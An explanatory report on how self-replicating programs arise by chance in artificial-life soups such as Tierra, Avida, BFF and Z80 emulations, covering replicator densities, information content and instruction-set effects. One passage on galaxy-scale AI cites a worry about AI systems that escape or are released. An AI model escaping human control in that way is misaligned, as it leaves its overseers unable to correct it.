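# Chance emergence of self-replicating programs: from artificial-life experiments to the computing of a galaxy

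## What does it mean for a self-replicator to appear by chance?

A self-replicator is a program that, when run, makes a copy of itself that can do the same. People have written such programs for decades, but they can also arise by chance. Since around 1990, researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, have filled computer memories with random instructions and let the instructions run and overwrite one another. In some of these experiments, the memory ended up full of code that copies itself.

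Most of these researchers want to understand the origin of life on Earth, which happened at least once and left no record of how long it took. Some of their experiments produce replicators within a minute. Some writers on the future of AI imagine a civilisation of AI systems that computes with the energy of a whole galaxy for billions of years, and the experiments raise the question of whether replicators would also appear by chance in its computers.

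A quine, a program that prints its own source code, does not meet this definition unless something then runs the printout. The individuals in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm do not meet it either, because the surrounding software copies them. In the experiments relevant here, the system never imposes replication, as Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) put it in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. Replication happens only if the running code copies itself.

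A program can copy itself with a single loop. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) took a replicator that had arisen in one of their runs and tidied it up to show how it works. It occupies 64 bytes (a byte is a number from 0 to 255) and lies in memory next to another program of the same length. It is written in BFF, a ten-instruction descendant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. The working part is the five-symbol loop `[{.>]`. Two pointers, a read head and a write head, both start at the program's first byte. On each pass of the loop, the write head steps one place left, the byte under the read head is copied to the place under the write head, and the read head steps one place right. Memory wraps round, so the write head's first step left takes it to the last byte of the neighbour. After 64 passes, the program has overwritten the neighbour,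 whatever it contained, with a reversed copy of itself. Reversal would break most programs, but this one is a palindrome, so the copy is identical to the original.

Some replicators are simpler than this. In the early 1990s Walter Fontana ran populations of functions that take other functions as input, and the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, often filled the entire population. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this a trivial replicator, and some experimenters rule it out in advance. How easily replicators seem to arise depends a good deal on whether such cases are counted.

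### Seeded and unseeded experiments

The best-known experiments in this field began with a replicator already in place. In 1989 Tom Ray, a tropical ecologist, visited the artificial-life group at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute with a plan to run evolution inside a computer. Steen Rasmussen, a member of the group, was already experimenting with a "primordial soup" of machine instructions. As Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Rasmussen wanted self-replication to emerge by itself, while Ray wanted to "inoculate" his world with a replicator and study what came next. The rest of the group doubted both of them, thinking that computer code is brittle and random changes to it would yield only junk.

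Ray responded by designing a simulated computer, Tierra, on which a meaningless instruction does nothing instead of causing a crash. He put one hand-written program in it, the "ancestor", which Ray's *The Tierran Ancestor* (1995) describes step by step. It is 80 instructions long. It searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then starts the copy running independently. Forty-eight of its instructions do nothing when they run and serve only as markers. On the first night, in January 1990, shorter programs evolved that lacked the copying code and used their neighbours' instead.

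Avida, a later system in which programs also earn extra running time by doing logical calculations, usually starts with a hand-written self-replicator too. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) explains that experimenters wrote the first program by hand because they assumed that chance would never find a self-replicator. The paper's exhaustive search of short programs showed that this assumption was wrong.

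An experiment seeded with a replicator can show a lot about how replicators evolve, but not how long the first one would take to appear by chance, because the experimenter put it there at the start.

Unseeded experiments start from random programs. Cicala and colleagues credit the early ones to Rasmussen and to Pargellis in the 1990s. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017) concerns one such system, Amoeba, which was inspired by Tierra but starts with randomly selected operations in memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how John Koza searched at random among Lisp programs, found some that replicated, and evolved them further. The recent revival of the subject is due mostly to the BFF work of 2024 and the studies that followed it.

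### Soup, interaction, epoch

The unseeded experiments at the centre of the current literature use a soup, a population of short programs, usually random at the start, that the computer runs and rewrites without any stated goal. Each program is a tape, a fixed-length string of bytes that serves as both program and memory. Because there is no separate place for data, a program that writes always overwrites code, either its own or another program's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues usually fill their soup with 131,072 tapes of 64 bytes, about 8.4 million bytes in all.

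In an interaction, the computer picks two tapes, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, and cuts it back into two. In BFF, a run lasts until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters. Both halves then return to the soup with any changes the run made. Execution begins at the first byte of the first tape, so the program on the left acts before the one on the right. No tapes are added to or removed from the population, so a program spreads only when its bytes replace another's.

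An epoch is one round in which the programs pair up and run. If all 131,072 programs in a soup pair up, an epoch contains 65,536 interactions. Most experimenters also add noise by giving every byte a small chance of turning into a random one during each epoch. At the default mutation rate in the BFF experiments, 0.024%, noise alters about 2,000 bytes per epoch.

Experimenters vary all of these conditions. In some soups any two tapes can interact, while in others the tapes sit on a grid and only near neighbours can. Cicala and colleagues use 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor that they emulate in software. They also relax the rule about goals by giving a program more chances to interact if it correctly evaluates a polynomial, though it still has to do its own copying.

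### First appearance and takeover

The first appearance of a self-replicator is easy to confuse with takeover. The first appearance is the moment when a working self-replicator first exists. Takeover happens later, if at all, when copies of a replicator fill much of the soup.

For a long time, experimenters' methods could detect only a replicator's takeover of the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tracked their soups by compressing them. Random bytes hardly compress, but thousands of copies of one program compress very well, so the compressed size drops sharply when a replicator spreads. A single replicator among 131,072 tapes makes up less than one part in 100,000 of the soup, too little to measurably change the compressed size.

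The researchers traced one takeover to its source by tagging every byte in the run with its place and time of origin. They located the first replicator on one tape at epoch 2,355, but a different family of replicators eventually took over. As the researchers used it, the method starts from a soup that replicators have already taken over, and a replicator that appeared and died out would leave little to trace.

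Such losses are probably common. In another test, they put one hand-written replicator into each of 1,000 random soups and ran them for 128 epochs. Copies of it took over in only 22% of the runs. A lone replicator has an even chance of being the right-hand tape in its next interaction, where the code on the left may destroy it before it has done anything, and noise can break it too. Replicators that arise by chance could be cruder, so one hand-written program may be a poor guide to their survival. But if replicators can be lost in this way, the number of takeovers understates the number of first appearances.

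Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since built a detector that tests programs one at a time. It places a program beside a tape of random noise and runs the pair. The contents of the second half then become the next program, which is run beside fresh noise, and so on for five generations. The detector repeats this process nine times, each time starting from the original program, then counts how many of the 64 byte positions still match the original in at least three of the nine results. It similarly counts the positions where the nine final second halves agree with each other. The program's score is the lower of the two counts, and a program that scores 48 or more counts as a self-replicator.

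The test deliberately tolerates some mismatch because many replicators leave a few idle bytes uncopied and some reverse themselves at each generation. The palindrome above also copies itself in reverse, but its reversed copy is identical to the original. The experimenters call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but report that their results change little for any threshold above about 20. The test lets them record first appearances directly, including those of replicators that vanish before they spread.

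### Waiting time as a hazard rate

Since a replicator arrives at random, no single number describes how long it takes. The usual tool is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is constant, and write it h. Over a very short stretch of time dt, the chance that nothing happens is 1 − h·dt. Multiply these chances together over a total time T and the chance of nothing at all comes to exp(−hT). The chance that the event has happened by time T is therefore

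P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT),

and the average wait is 1/h. When hT is small, P is close to hT, so doubling the time doubles the chance. When hT is much larger than 1, the event is nearly certain.

With default settings, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw a takeover within about 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 BFF runs. Setting P to 0.4 and T to 16,000 in the formula gives a hazard of about 3.2 takeovers per 100,000 epochs, or an average wait of about 31,000 epochs. If that hazard held from the beginning, about four runs in 1,000 should see a takeover within the first 128 epochs. In a separate batch of 1,000 short runs, three did. This is weak evidence for a constant hazard, because three events are too few to distinguish it from one that starts at half its later strength. There is some reason to expect the hazard to drift, because the mix of bytes in a soup changes as it runs. If the hazard varies,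 hT in the formula is replaced by the hazard added up over time.

The figure of 3.2 per 100,000 is the hazard of takeover. The hazard of first appearance must be at least as high, but it cannot be determined from those runs because nobody counted the replicators that died. A hazard per epoch also does not carry over between soups of different sizes, because an epoch in a larger soup contains more interactions. Knierim and colleagues prefer to count trials, meaning programs tested for self-replication. They count two trials per interaction because each interaction may change both tapes.

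### Why anyone asks about a galaxy

Some writers on advanced AI expect it to lead to a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a single power without rivals. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes this view in order to attack it. An AI that improves itself would outgrow all competitors, then spread perfect copies of itself through the galaxy at close to the speed of light, with enough error correction to keep its values fixed permanently. *Weak point in most important century lock in* offers a milder version, in which a mostly digital society could stay stable for billions of years by keeping multiple copies of anything important and using them to undo any change.

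Palladium's political objection is that any agent that large must divide its work among parts, which develop their own interests and come into conflict when no outside enemy unites them. The evidence is mostly analogy with human states and minds, along with some theorems about the limits of self-reference that the essay calls only suggestive. Self-replicators that arise by chance could also end uniformity, but without factions or a change of values. They would only need to copy themselves faster than the surrounding system removes them.

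People already have a related worry about today's AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry grants that natural selection works in software as well as in living things, and that selfish digital replicators cannot be ruled out. He is concerned with AI systems that people build and that later escape or are released, and he does not think current techniques are close to producing that danger. This report considers replicators that arise by chance, without anyone building them.

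There are two opposing answers to whether a self-replicator would appear by chance in a galaxy's computing. One is that scale makes it certain. A galaxy's energy can power so many operations over so long a time that even a tiny chance per operation, multiplied by all of them, comes to far more than 1. The other is that computers built for a purpose never give replicators a chance to appear this way. They run programs that someone wrote or chose, on hardware that checks and corrects its errors, and they do not leave random tapes to overwrite one another. On this view, most of the galaxy's operations are not trials, so multiplying by their number is a mistake.

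## How rare are self-replicators among random programs?

The number of random programs a computer must test to find a self-replicator depends on the density of replicators, which is the share of all programs of a given length that replicate themselves. If one program in a million replicates, the search takes a million trials on average. The density gives only a baseline for soup experiments, because programs in a soup do not stay random once they start rewriting each other.

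Avida users long estimated the density of self-replicators from a hand-written one, which has 15 instructions chosen from a set of 26. If no other program of that length replicated, random sampling would find it about once in 26^15 (1.7 × 10^21) tries. Adami (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations Concerning the Origin of Life*, calculated that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second, would need more than 50,000 years to find it. This estimate turned out to be too pessimistic by a factor of about 100 trillion, because a replicator's length is a poor guide to how much of it has to be right.

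### Information content instead of length

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, put the odds in terms of information content. Let D be the number of symbols in the alphabet and L the length of a program. There are N = D^L possible programs, and N_e of them replicate. Before anyone knows anything about a randomly drawn program, the uncertainty about which one it is equals log N. Learning that it replicates narrows the field to N_e candidates and leaves an uncertainty of log N_e. The information content I is the difference between the two:

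I = log_D N − log_D N_e = −log_D (N_e / N).

A random draw hits a replicator with probability P = N_e / N, so

P = D^(−I).

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of I. With base D, the unit is one fully determined symbol, which Adami calls a "mer". With base 2, the unit is the bit, so P = 2^(−I) and each extra bit halves the probability. In Avida, where D is 26, one mer is about 4.7 bits.

*Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (Adami and C G, 2021) notes that the biologist Jack Szostak had already proposed the same quantity under the name "functional information". The relation is true by definition, since I is calculated by counting replicators. It is informative about the world only when combined with the further claim that I stays roughly the same as programs get longer.

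Adami and LaBar's example shows why one might expect that. In it, a string of letters replicates if and only if it contains the word "origins." Only one seven-letter string out of 26^7, or about 8 billion, qualifies. A billion random tries would therefore have about one chance in eight of finding it, and when Adami and LaBar made a billion tries, the word did not come up. There are 26^1,000 strings of 1,000 letters, but about one in 8 million contains the word, because it can start in any of 994 places and the other 993 letters can be anything. Replicators are therefore easier to find among the longer strings, which still need only seven correct letters.

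### Counting replicators in Avida

An Avida program runs on a simulated processor with 26 instructions. Three of them are for reproduction: one reserves memory for an offspring, one copies a single instruction into it, and one splits off the finished copy. The rest do arithmetic, move numbers around or control which instruction runs next. Each instruction has a letter from a to z, so a program can be written as a string of letters. The hand-written replicator is wzcagczvfcaxgab.

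Adami and LaBar drew a billion random programs at each of the lengths 8, 15 and 30, and 300 million at length 100, with every instruction equally likely. They ran each program by itself and counted it as a replicator if it divided before executing 20 times as many instructions as it contained, and if its offspring could also reproduce. The second condition kept the counts from being too high, because many programs divided into two that could do nothing further. Offspring did not have to be exact copies, and most of the replicators they found had offspring of a different length from their own.

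Researchers can test every possible program at short lengths. Adami and LaBar did this for lengths 5 and 6, and C G and colleagues did it for lengths 7 and 8. C G and Adami (2021) then tested all 5.43 trillion programs of length 9 in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*.

| Length | Programs tested | Replicators found | One replicator in | Information content (bits) |
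|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 11.9 million | 0 | | |
| 6 | all 309 million | 0 | | |
| 7 | all 8.03 billion | 0 | | |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 228 million | 27.8 |
| 9 | all 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 150 million | 27.2 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 17 million | 24.0 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 9.4 million | 23.2 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 18 million | 24.1 |

A self-replicator needs at least eight instructions. The information content of self-replicators stays between 23 and 28 bits as their length grows more than twelvefold from that minimum. If every instruction in a program of length 100 had to be right, the information content would be 470 bits.

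The estimate of the information needed for a replicator of length 15 was about 70 bits based on the hand-written program, but only 24 bits, or about five instructions' worth, based on the sample. Adami had supposed that almost every instruction in such a compact program was necessary. But at 58 per billion, there must be roughly 100 trillion replicators of length 15, and the hand-written program is just one of them. The thousand processors that were supposed to run for 50,000 years would have found 58 replicators every second.

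The same caution applies to Adami's comparison with chemistry. The biochemists Lincoln and Joyce made a set of RNA molecules that replicate one another, and Adami estimates that it contains about 86 bits of information, which would make a random search for it hopeless. But that figure comes from one system that people built out of existing RNA enzymes, and it may overstate the minimum a replicator needs, as the hand-written Avida program did. Nobody can count all the RNA replicators of a given length the way one can in Avida.

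Adami and LaBar had found six replicators among a billion random programs of length 8, where the complete count implies an expected number of about 4.4. C G and colleagues take this agreement as support for the information theory of life's emergence. The support is weak, because both numbers measure the same density, one from a sample and one from a full count, so their agreement shows that the sample was fair. The narrow range of values in the table's last column does support the theory.

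### Why the information content drifts with length

That variation is too large to be chance, though. The yield almost doubles between lengths 15 and 30, then drops by nearly half at length 100. Adami and LaBar attribute the rise to the way programs begin and end. In the "origins" example, adding one letter to the seven-letter strings gives 26 times as many strings, but 52 of them now contain the word instead of one. The extra letter comes before the word in 26 of these and after it in the other 26. The density therefore doubles and the measured information content drops by one bit, although the word still has seven letters. A longer Avida program likewise has more places to put the instructions needed for replication.

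This trend cannot continue indefinitely, since a long enough program would then need no information at all. Adami and LaBar suggest that "kill" instructions, which prevent replication wherever they appear, reverse it. The absence of these instructions does not encode how to replicate, but a program must still lack them to replicate, and a longer random program is less likely to. If one of the 26 instructions were fatal wherever it appeared, about 31% of random programs of length 30 would be free of it, but only 2% of those of length 100.

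Adami and LaBar did not identify such an instruction. If an instruction were fatal everywhere, the yield would fall about fifteenfold between those two lengths, far more than observed, unless the extra room in longer programs made up most of the loss. More likely, some instructions are harmful only in some places. The evidence that the yield falls at all is thin, since it rests on 17 replicators.

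### Drawing symbols with unequal frequencies

All of these searches gave every instruction the same chance. Replicators use some instructions more than others, so a search can find more replicators by favouring those instructions, a method called biased sampling. Adami and LaBar illustrate it with a typewriter that types each letter as often as it occurs in English. When all letters are equally likely, a billion random seven-letter strings contain "origins" about 0.12 times on average. With English frequencies they estimated about 1.5, and when they tried it, they found the word twice. The same bias makes words with many rare letters, such as q and z, harder to find.

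They then did the same for Avida. They pooled the 58 replicators from the random search at length 15, counted how often each instruction occurred in them, and generated another billion programs using those frequencies. This time they found 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many.

Their formula for the gain uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the symbols are spread. With logarithms to base D, it equals 1 if all symbols are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. Let H_b be the average entropy at each position among the replicators. If the positions are independent of one another, the information content in mers is I = L(1 − H_b), because each position of a random program has entropy 1 and each position of a replicator only H_b. If the random programs come from unequal frequencies with entropy H*, less is left to chance, and the 1 becomes H*. Dividing the new probability by the old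 one gives the gain:

E = D^(−L(H* − H_b)) / D^(−L(1 − H_b)) = D^(L(1 − H*)).

H_b cancels, so the gain seems to depend only on the program's length and how uneven the frequencies are. At length 15, H* was 0.91, so the formula gives a gain of 26^(15 × 0.09), or about 81.

Uneven instruction frequencies do not always help the search, although a careless reading of the formula suggests they do. Adami and LaBar give the example of the instruction that splits off the finished copy. Leaving it out makes the frequencies less even, but no program can replicate without it, so the search would find nothing.

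A random program's probability is the product of the frequencies of its instructions. When all D instructions are equally common, each frequency is 1/D, so bias multiplies the probability by D × (frequency of the instruction) at each position. Suppose that a replicator of length 8 contains each of the three reproduction instructions once, and that a biased source supplies each of them at half the equal-frequency rate. Those three positions make the replicator eight times rarer. The other five positions offset a little of this, because the remaining instructions become slightly more common, and the replicator ends up about six times rarer. If the source never supplies one of the three reproduction instructions, the replicator cannot appear.

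This calculation also explains part of the difference between 81 and 250. When the frequencies come from the replicators themselves, the formula gives their average gain on a logarithmic scale. The number of replicators found depends on the ordinary average, which is always at least as high. A few programs made up mostly of favoured instructions raise it because they gain enormously and make up much of the yield. Adami and LaBar point to two other causes: the formula ignores correlations between positions and assumes that every position has the same entropy.

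The results at other lengths show how much the gain depends on the quality of the sample used to set the bias. At length 30, only a few instructions have to be right, and the rest make the frequencies almost even, with an entropy of 0.98. The formula gives a gain of about 7, but the search found about 28 times as many replicators as before. At length 8, the formula gives a gain of about 1,900, but the biased search found 230 replicators per 100 million programs, only about 500 times the true density. The count may leave out repeated finds, but the small sample would also cause a shortfall. The frequencies came from just six replicators, which together use 12 of the 26 instructions, so the search could not find any replicator containing one of the other 14.

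Frequencies taken from one program length also yield fewer replicators at another length than that length's own frequencies do. At length 30, the frequencies from length 15 gave 144 replicators per 100 million programs, against 297 with those from length 30. At length 8, the frequencies from length 15 gave about 16 per 100 million, against 230 with those from length 8. Both rates were still well above what equal frequencies yield.

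Adami and LaBar also repeated the procedure twice, first taking frequencies from the 14,495 replicators of the biased search and then from the replicators that the next search found. Each round found more replicators, but the improvement shrank every time.

Rupp and colleagues searched for Avida replicators of length 100 using biased instruction frequencies and found 10 in 200 million programs, or 50 per billion. Adami took this as a demonstration of what bias can do, because he assumed that such a replicator needs 15 instructions' worth of information, which would put it out of reach of an unbiased search. But the later unbiased search at that length found 17 in 300 million, or 57 per billion, so the comparison gives no sign that the bias helped. The two searches may have used different versions of Avida, since the frequencies that Adami reproduces come from a version with 29 instructions.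 The experiment at length 15 is much better evidence of the effect of bias, because it compares biased and unbiased searches directly.

Bias also makes replicators more common outside Avida. In BFF, Knierim and colleagues found about one replicator per 29 million programs with uniformly random bytes, and one per 94,000 to 1.7 million with biased bytes. But bias does not make every target reachable. Adami and LaBar estimate that random typing has one chance in about 3 × 10^42 of producing the first 30 characters of Hamlet's soliloquy, and using English letter frequencies improves the odds by a factor of only about 46,700.

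For the origin of life, the question is whether the building blocks occur in nature at frequencies that favour replicators. Without life, the building blocks of proteins and other large molecules form at very unequal rates, and Adami and LaBar think that in many cases this makes a replicator less likely to appear by chance. They add that the rates vary between environments, so some places may have had much better odds than others.

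### Replicators lie close together

Instruction frequencies don't capture how instructions work in combination. Adami and C G measured how much this matters, using all 36,171 replicators of length 9. They scored programs by how typical their instructions were of replicators, first one position at a time and then in pairs, threes and fours. Scores based on single positions separated replicators from random programs almost perfectly, but did much worse with near misses, which are programs that fail to replicate but are one or two instructions away from a program that does. Scores based on groups of four separated nearly all the near misses from replicators as well. Single-instruction frequencies can therefore guide a random search towards programs similar to replicators, but most of what distinguishes a replicator from similar programs that fail is in the combinations.

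C G and colleagues linked any two of the 914 replicators of length 8 that differ in exactly one instruction, which grouped them into 41 clusters. Twenty clusters consist of a single program, and the four largest, with 212, 199, 165 and 95 members, hold almost three quarters of the replicators. No cluster has between 4 and 13 members.

Self-replicators of length 8 are clustered. All but 20 of the 914 have at least one neighbour, a program differing in one instruction, that also replicates. Each program has 200 neighbours, so if replicators were spread evenly, the chance that any of a replicator's neighbours also replicated would be about one in a million. At length 9, C G and Adami found one replicator for which 74 of its 225 neighbours also replicate, and others with no replicating neighbours.

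Clustering matters for a search that changes programs a little at a time, which can spend a very long time in regions with no replicators, but once it reaches one, others are often one step away. Clustering makes no difference to a search that draws each program afresh, because the chance of finding a replicator on each draw depends only on how many there are in total.

The clusters of length 8 fall into two types that repeat the copying step differently. All 914 programs contain the three reproduction instructions, but about three quarters repeat the step by jumping back to a marked place in memory, while the others jump by a distance held in one of the processor's registers. Turning one type into the other, one change at a time, always passes through programs that do not replicate. Which type arises first by chance could therefore matter for a long time, since the two also differ in how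 well they evolve. C G and colleagues say that a path made up entirely of replicators may exist if programs can grow longer.

Replicators of length 9 are more connected than those of length 8. C G and Adami merged programs that are the same loop of instructions with a different starting point, which reduced the count from 36,171 to 30,547. These form 84 clusters, the largest of which has 27,753 members, or about 91% of the total. Some of this concentration comes from the merging. Without it, the four largest clusters together hold 87% of the replicators, which is still a larger share than the four largest hold at length 8.

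## Why do replicators appear quickly in some instruction sets and never in others?

Avida has instructions that carry out much of reproduction, so a program of only eight instructions can copy itself. In other languages, the length of the shortest replicator and the time one takes to appear both vary. In one dialect of the language Forth, a single byte can be a replicator. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write takes 60 bytes, and none appeared by chance.

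Most of the systems in the table come from their experiments, which used either the soup of short tapes or a single long tape. The long tape is usually 65,536 bytes. Execution starts at random positions on it, and programs have no fixed boundaries. The waits are in different units, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| System | Short replicator | Result from a random start |
|---|---|---|
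| Forth, soup | 1 byte | Takeover in almost all of 1,000 runs within 1,000 epochs |
| Intel 8080, long tape | 2 bytes, repeated | Replicators appear |
| Coreworld | 2 instructions | Replicators often take over |
| Z80, soup | 4 bytes | Replicators appear reliably |
| BFF, soup | 5-byte loop and its mirror image | Takeover in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs |
| Forth, long tape | 7 instructions in the working part | Replicators appear after about 180 billion executed instructions |
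| Amoeba | 7 instructions, in colonies | Colonies appear |
| RSUBLEQ4, soup | 25 bytes | None in billions of executions |
| SUBLEQ, soup | 60 bytes | None in billions of executions |

### A BFF replicator, step by step

BFF has ten instructions, of which `<` and `>` move the read head and `{` and `}` move the write head. Two others, `+` and `-`, increase and decrease the byte under the read head by 1. The instruction `.` copies a byte from the read head to the write head, and `,` copies the other way. The brackets make loops, with `[` jumping ahead to the matching `]` if the byte under the read head is zero, and `]` jumping back to the matching `[` if that byte is not zero. The other 246 byte values do nothing when a program reaches them.

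The palindromic replicator from the BFF runs begins with the eight characters `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same eight in reverse order, with filler in between. When it runs as the left-hand tape, the two opening brackets test byte 0, which is the first bracket and so not zero, and execution enters the loop. On each pass, `{` moves the write head back through the neighbouring tape, `.` copies a byte, `>` moves the read head forward, and `]` returns execution to `{` if the byte under the read head is not zero.

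Each pass takes four steps, so the 64th pass ends at step 258 of a run that can last 8,192 steps. The neighbour is now a mirror image of the program, and both heads are at byte 64. The loop keeps running, and the next pass copies byte 64 onto byte 63. These two bytes are already equal, as are all the later pairs, so for the rest of the run the program overwrites itself with identical bytes.

The mirrored half of the tape never runs in the original but becomes the working part of the copy, so this replicator must contain its five-symbol loop twice.

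The outer loop, closed by `-]`, lets copying continue past zeros. A zero under the read head ends the inner loop, and without the outer loop copying would stop there. The `-` lowers the zero by 1, which wraps round to 255, so the outer closing bracket tests a nonzero byte and sends execution back to continue copying. In the run that the researchers traced, the first replicator could not tolerate zeros, and a period of "zero-poisoning" followed its appearance before a different family took over.

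### Two ways to copy on a Z80

In the Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues, two 32-byte tapes form a 64-byte memory, and addresses wrap round at 64. A Z80 program works mostly through registers, which are small stores inside the processor. The register pairs HL, DE and BC all hold zero when an interaction begins. Another register, the stack pointer, starts at the last byte of memory. The stack is an area of memory that the processor fills from the top down, so anything a program pushes onto it lands in the neighbour's tape.

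The replicators that appear first use the stack. The simplest consists of the two bytes 01 C5 (in hexadecimal), repeated to the end of the tape. The byte 01 loads the next two bytes, C5 and 01, into BC as data. The byte after them, another C5, runs as an instruction and pushes the contents of BC onto the stack, which writes C5 01 near the end of the neighbour. Each further load and push writes the same two bytes just below the previous pair. Such a replicator uses its whole tape because it needs four bytes of code to write two bytes of copy.

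Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found the same pair on the 8080, an older processor, in the long-tape setting, where execution can start at any byte. If it starts on a C5, the push runs before any load and writes two zeros. On the 8080, zero is an instruction that does nothing, so the zeros do no harm and the next load works normally.

The replicators that later displace the stack copiers use LDIR, the Z80's block-copy instruction. Cicala and colleagues give a version that needs four bytes, 1E 20 ED B0:

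1. 1E 20 puts the number 32 into register E, the lower half of DE. DE now holds the address of the neighbour's first byte.
2. ED B0 is LDIR. It copies the byte at address HL to address DE, adds 1 to both addresses, subtracts 1 from BC, and repeats until BC reaches zero.

HL already holds 0, the address of the program's own first byte. BC also holds 0, which LDIR treats as a count of 65,536 because it subtracts 1 from BC before testing for zero. After 32 repetitions the neighbour is an exact copy. The instruction then keeps copying identical bytes round the memory until the run reaches its limit of 512 steps. The other 28 bytes of the tape can be anything, and LDIR copies them too.

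Because addresses wrap at 64, the second byte could also be 60, A0 or E0. So four of the 256^4 possible four-byte sequences, about one in a billion, work at the start of a tape. The population of 524,288 random tapes has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one of them initially, though the chance is higher if harmless instructions can come before the sequence.

Evolution also found a version that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, in which one byte serves as both a harmless instruction and the neighbour's address. The program begins E0 5E. The first byte is a conditional return, which has no effect because its condition is false at the start of a run. The second loads register E with the byte at address HL, which is the program's own first byte, E0. In decimal that is 224, which wraps round to 32, the address of the neighbour.

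### What shortens a replicator

These programs are short because the processor or interpreter does most of the copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* points out that in program-based systems generally, much of the machinery that builds the copy lies outside the program, in operations such as decoding instructions, allocating memory and dividing the copy from its parent. A replicator's length therefore measures only what the program itself has to specify.

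In Forth, a replicator can be a single instruction. Forth instructions take their inputs from a stack of numbers. In the dialect that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used for their soup, the byte 0C copies the byte at the address on top of the stack to the position 64 places further on, and an empty stack counts as address 0. If 0C is the first byte of the left-hand tape, it therefore copies itself to the first byte of the right-hand tape, and the copy does the same when its tape is later on the left. About one random tape in 256 begins with this byte, so a soup of the usual 131,072 tapes contains some 500 replicators before any program has run.

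A one-byte replicator is trivial, like Fontana's identity function, and Knierim and colleagues' detector would miss it because it requires 48 of 64 bytes to match. But replicators that copy whole tapes followed fairly quickly and built on the single byte. Most of the 64 bytes in these replicators can vary without stopping replication, and the experimenters saw several slightly different versions competing after 20,000 steps on a grid.

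A copy instruction that also moves a pointer saves more code. In the BFF dialect that Knierim and colleagues used most, copying a byte also moves the read head, so a minimal copying loop takes four bytes instead of five. LDIR saves even more because it moves both pointers, counts and repeats.

Other shortcuts come from the way a system runs its programs. In Coreworld, Rasmussen's early system, many programs ran in parallel on a shared tape, and a pair of instructions often took over: MOV, which copies an instruction, and SPL, which starts a second line of execution. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes another case. The experimenters chose Amoeba's 32 instructions so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to replicate, but colonies of typically about 200 programs appeared whose members had only seven. A program normally needs some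 code to keep hold of its instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next. Colony members share pointers with their neighbours, so they can do without that code. Since each instruction is one choice out of 32, needing two fewer makes a suitable sequence about 1,000 times more likely.

The pointers' starting positions also matter. The stack copiers depend on a stack pointer that starts at the far end of the neighbour's tape. The BFF palindrome has to carry a mirrored loop because both heads start at the same byte. In the dialect used by Knierim and colleagues, the program's own bytes can place the heads elsewhere, and if the heads start exactly 64 places apart, a plain loop makes an exact copy in the right order. When Knierim and colleagues drew half their random bytes from the instructions, they found one replicator per 450,000 programs. When they added the value 64 to the set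 that supplied this half, so that this spacing came up more often, they found one per 94,000.

The heads' starting positions can also make copying too easy. In long-tape BFF, when both heads started where execution started, replicators without loops rapidly filled the tape. Replicators with loops arose only when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started the write head further along, apparently by more than 8 places.

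Instructions that do nothing also make replicators easier to find, because the working parts of a replicator can be spread apart and the rest of the tape can vary. Knierim and colleagues found one replicator per 29 million uniformly random tapes. That is about 150 times the frequency of a particular four-byte sequence at a particular position, which occurs in one tape out of 4.3 billion. Replicators are more common because a copying loop can sit at many positions, with filler between its symbols, and more than one kind of loop works.

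But harmless bytes take up room that instructions could use. In BFF, only 10 of the 256 byte values, or 4%, are instructions. Raising their share to half of all bytes made replicators about 64 times more common. In the Forth soup, 206 of the 256 values do something, although 128 of those are jumps.

### Why SUBLEQ makes replication hard

SUBLEQ can compute anything that any other general-purpose language can, yet replicators do not appear in it quickly, so universality alone is not enough. Its one instruction reads three numbers, a, b and c, subtracts the value at address b from the value at address a, and jumps to c if the result is zero or less. The language has no copy instruction and no heads or registers to hold an address. To copy a byte, a program has to clear the destination by subtracting it from itself, then transfer the value with further subtractions. To reach the next byte, it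 has to change the addresses inside its own instructions.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspected that the 60 bytes this took were too many, so they designed a more convenient variant, RSUBLEQ4. Each instruction reads four numbers and measures addresses from its own position. It can store the difference between two values in a third place, so a single instruction can copy a byte by subtracting zero from it. They wrote a 25-byte replicator for this variant, consisting of five four-byte instructions and five constants.

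1. The first instruction sets the source address to the start of the program.
2. The second adds 64 to the source address, by subtracting −64, to get the destination address.
3. The third copies one byte from source to destination. Both addresses are part of this instruction, so the program rewrites it on every pass.
4. The fourth adds 1 to the source address.
5. The fifth jumps back to the second until all 64 bytes are across.

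The BFF loop does the equivalent work with one symbol for copying, two for moving the heads and two brackets. An RSUBLEQ4 program has to compute its own pointers from stored constants. It can also contain little harmless filler, because any four bytes that execution reaches form an instruction, and a jump or address outside the memory ends the run.

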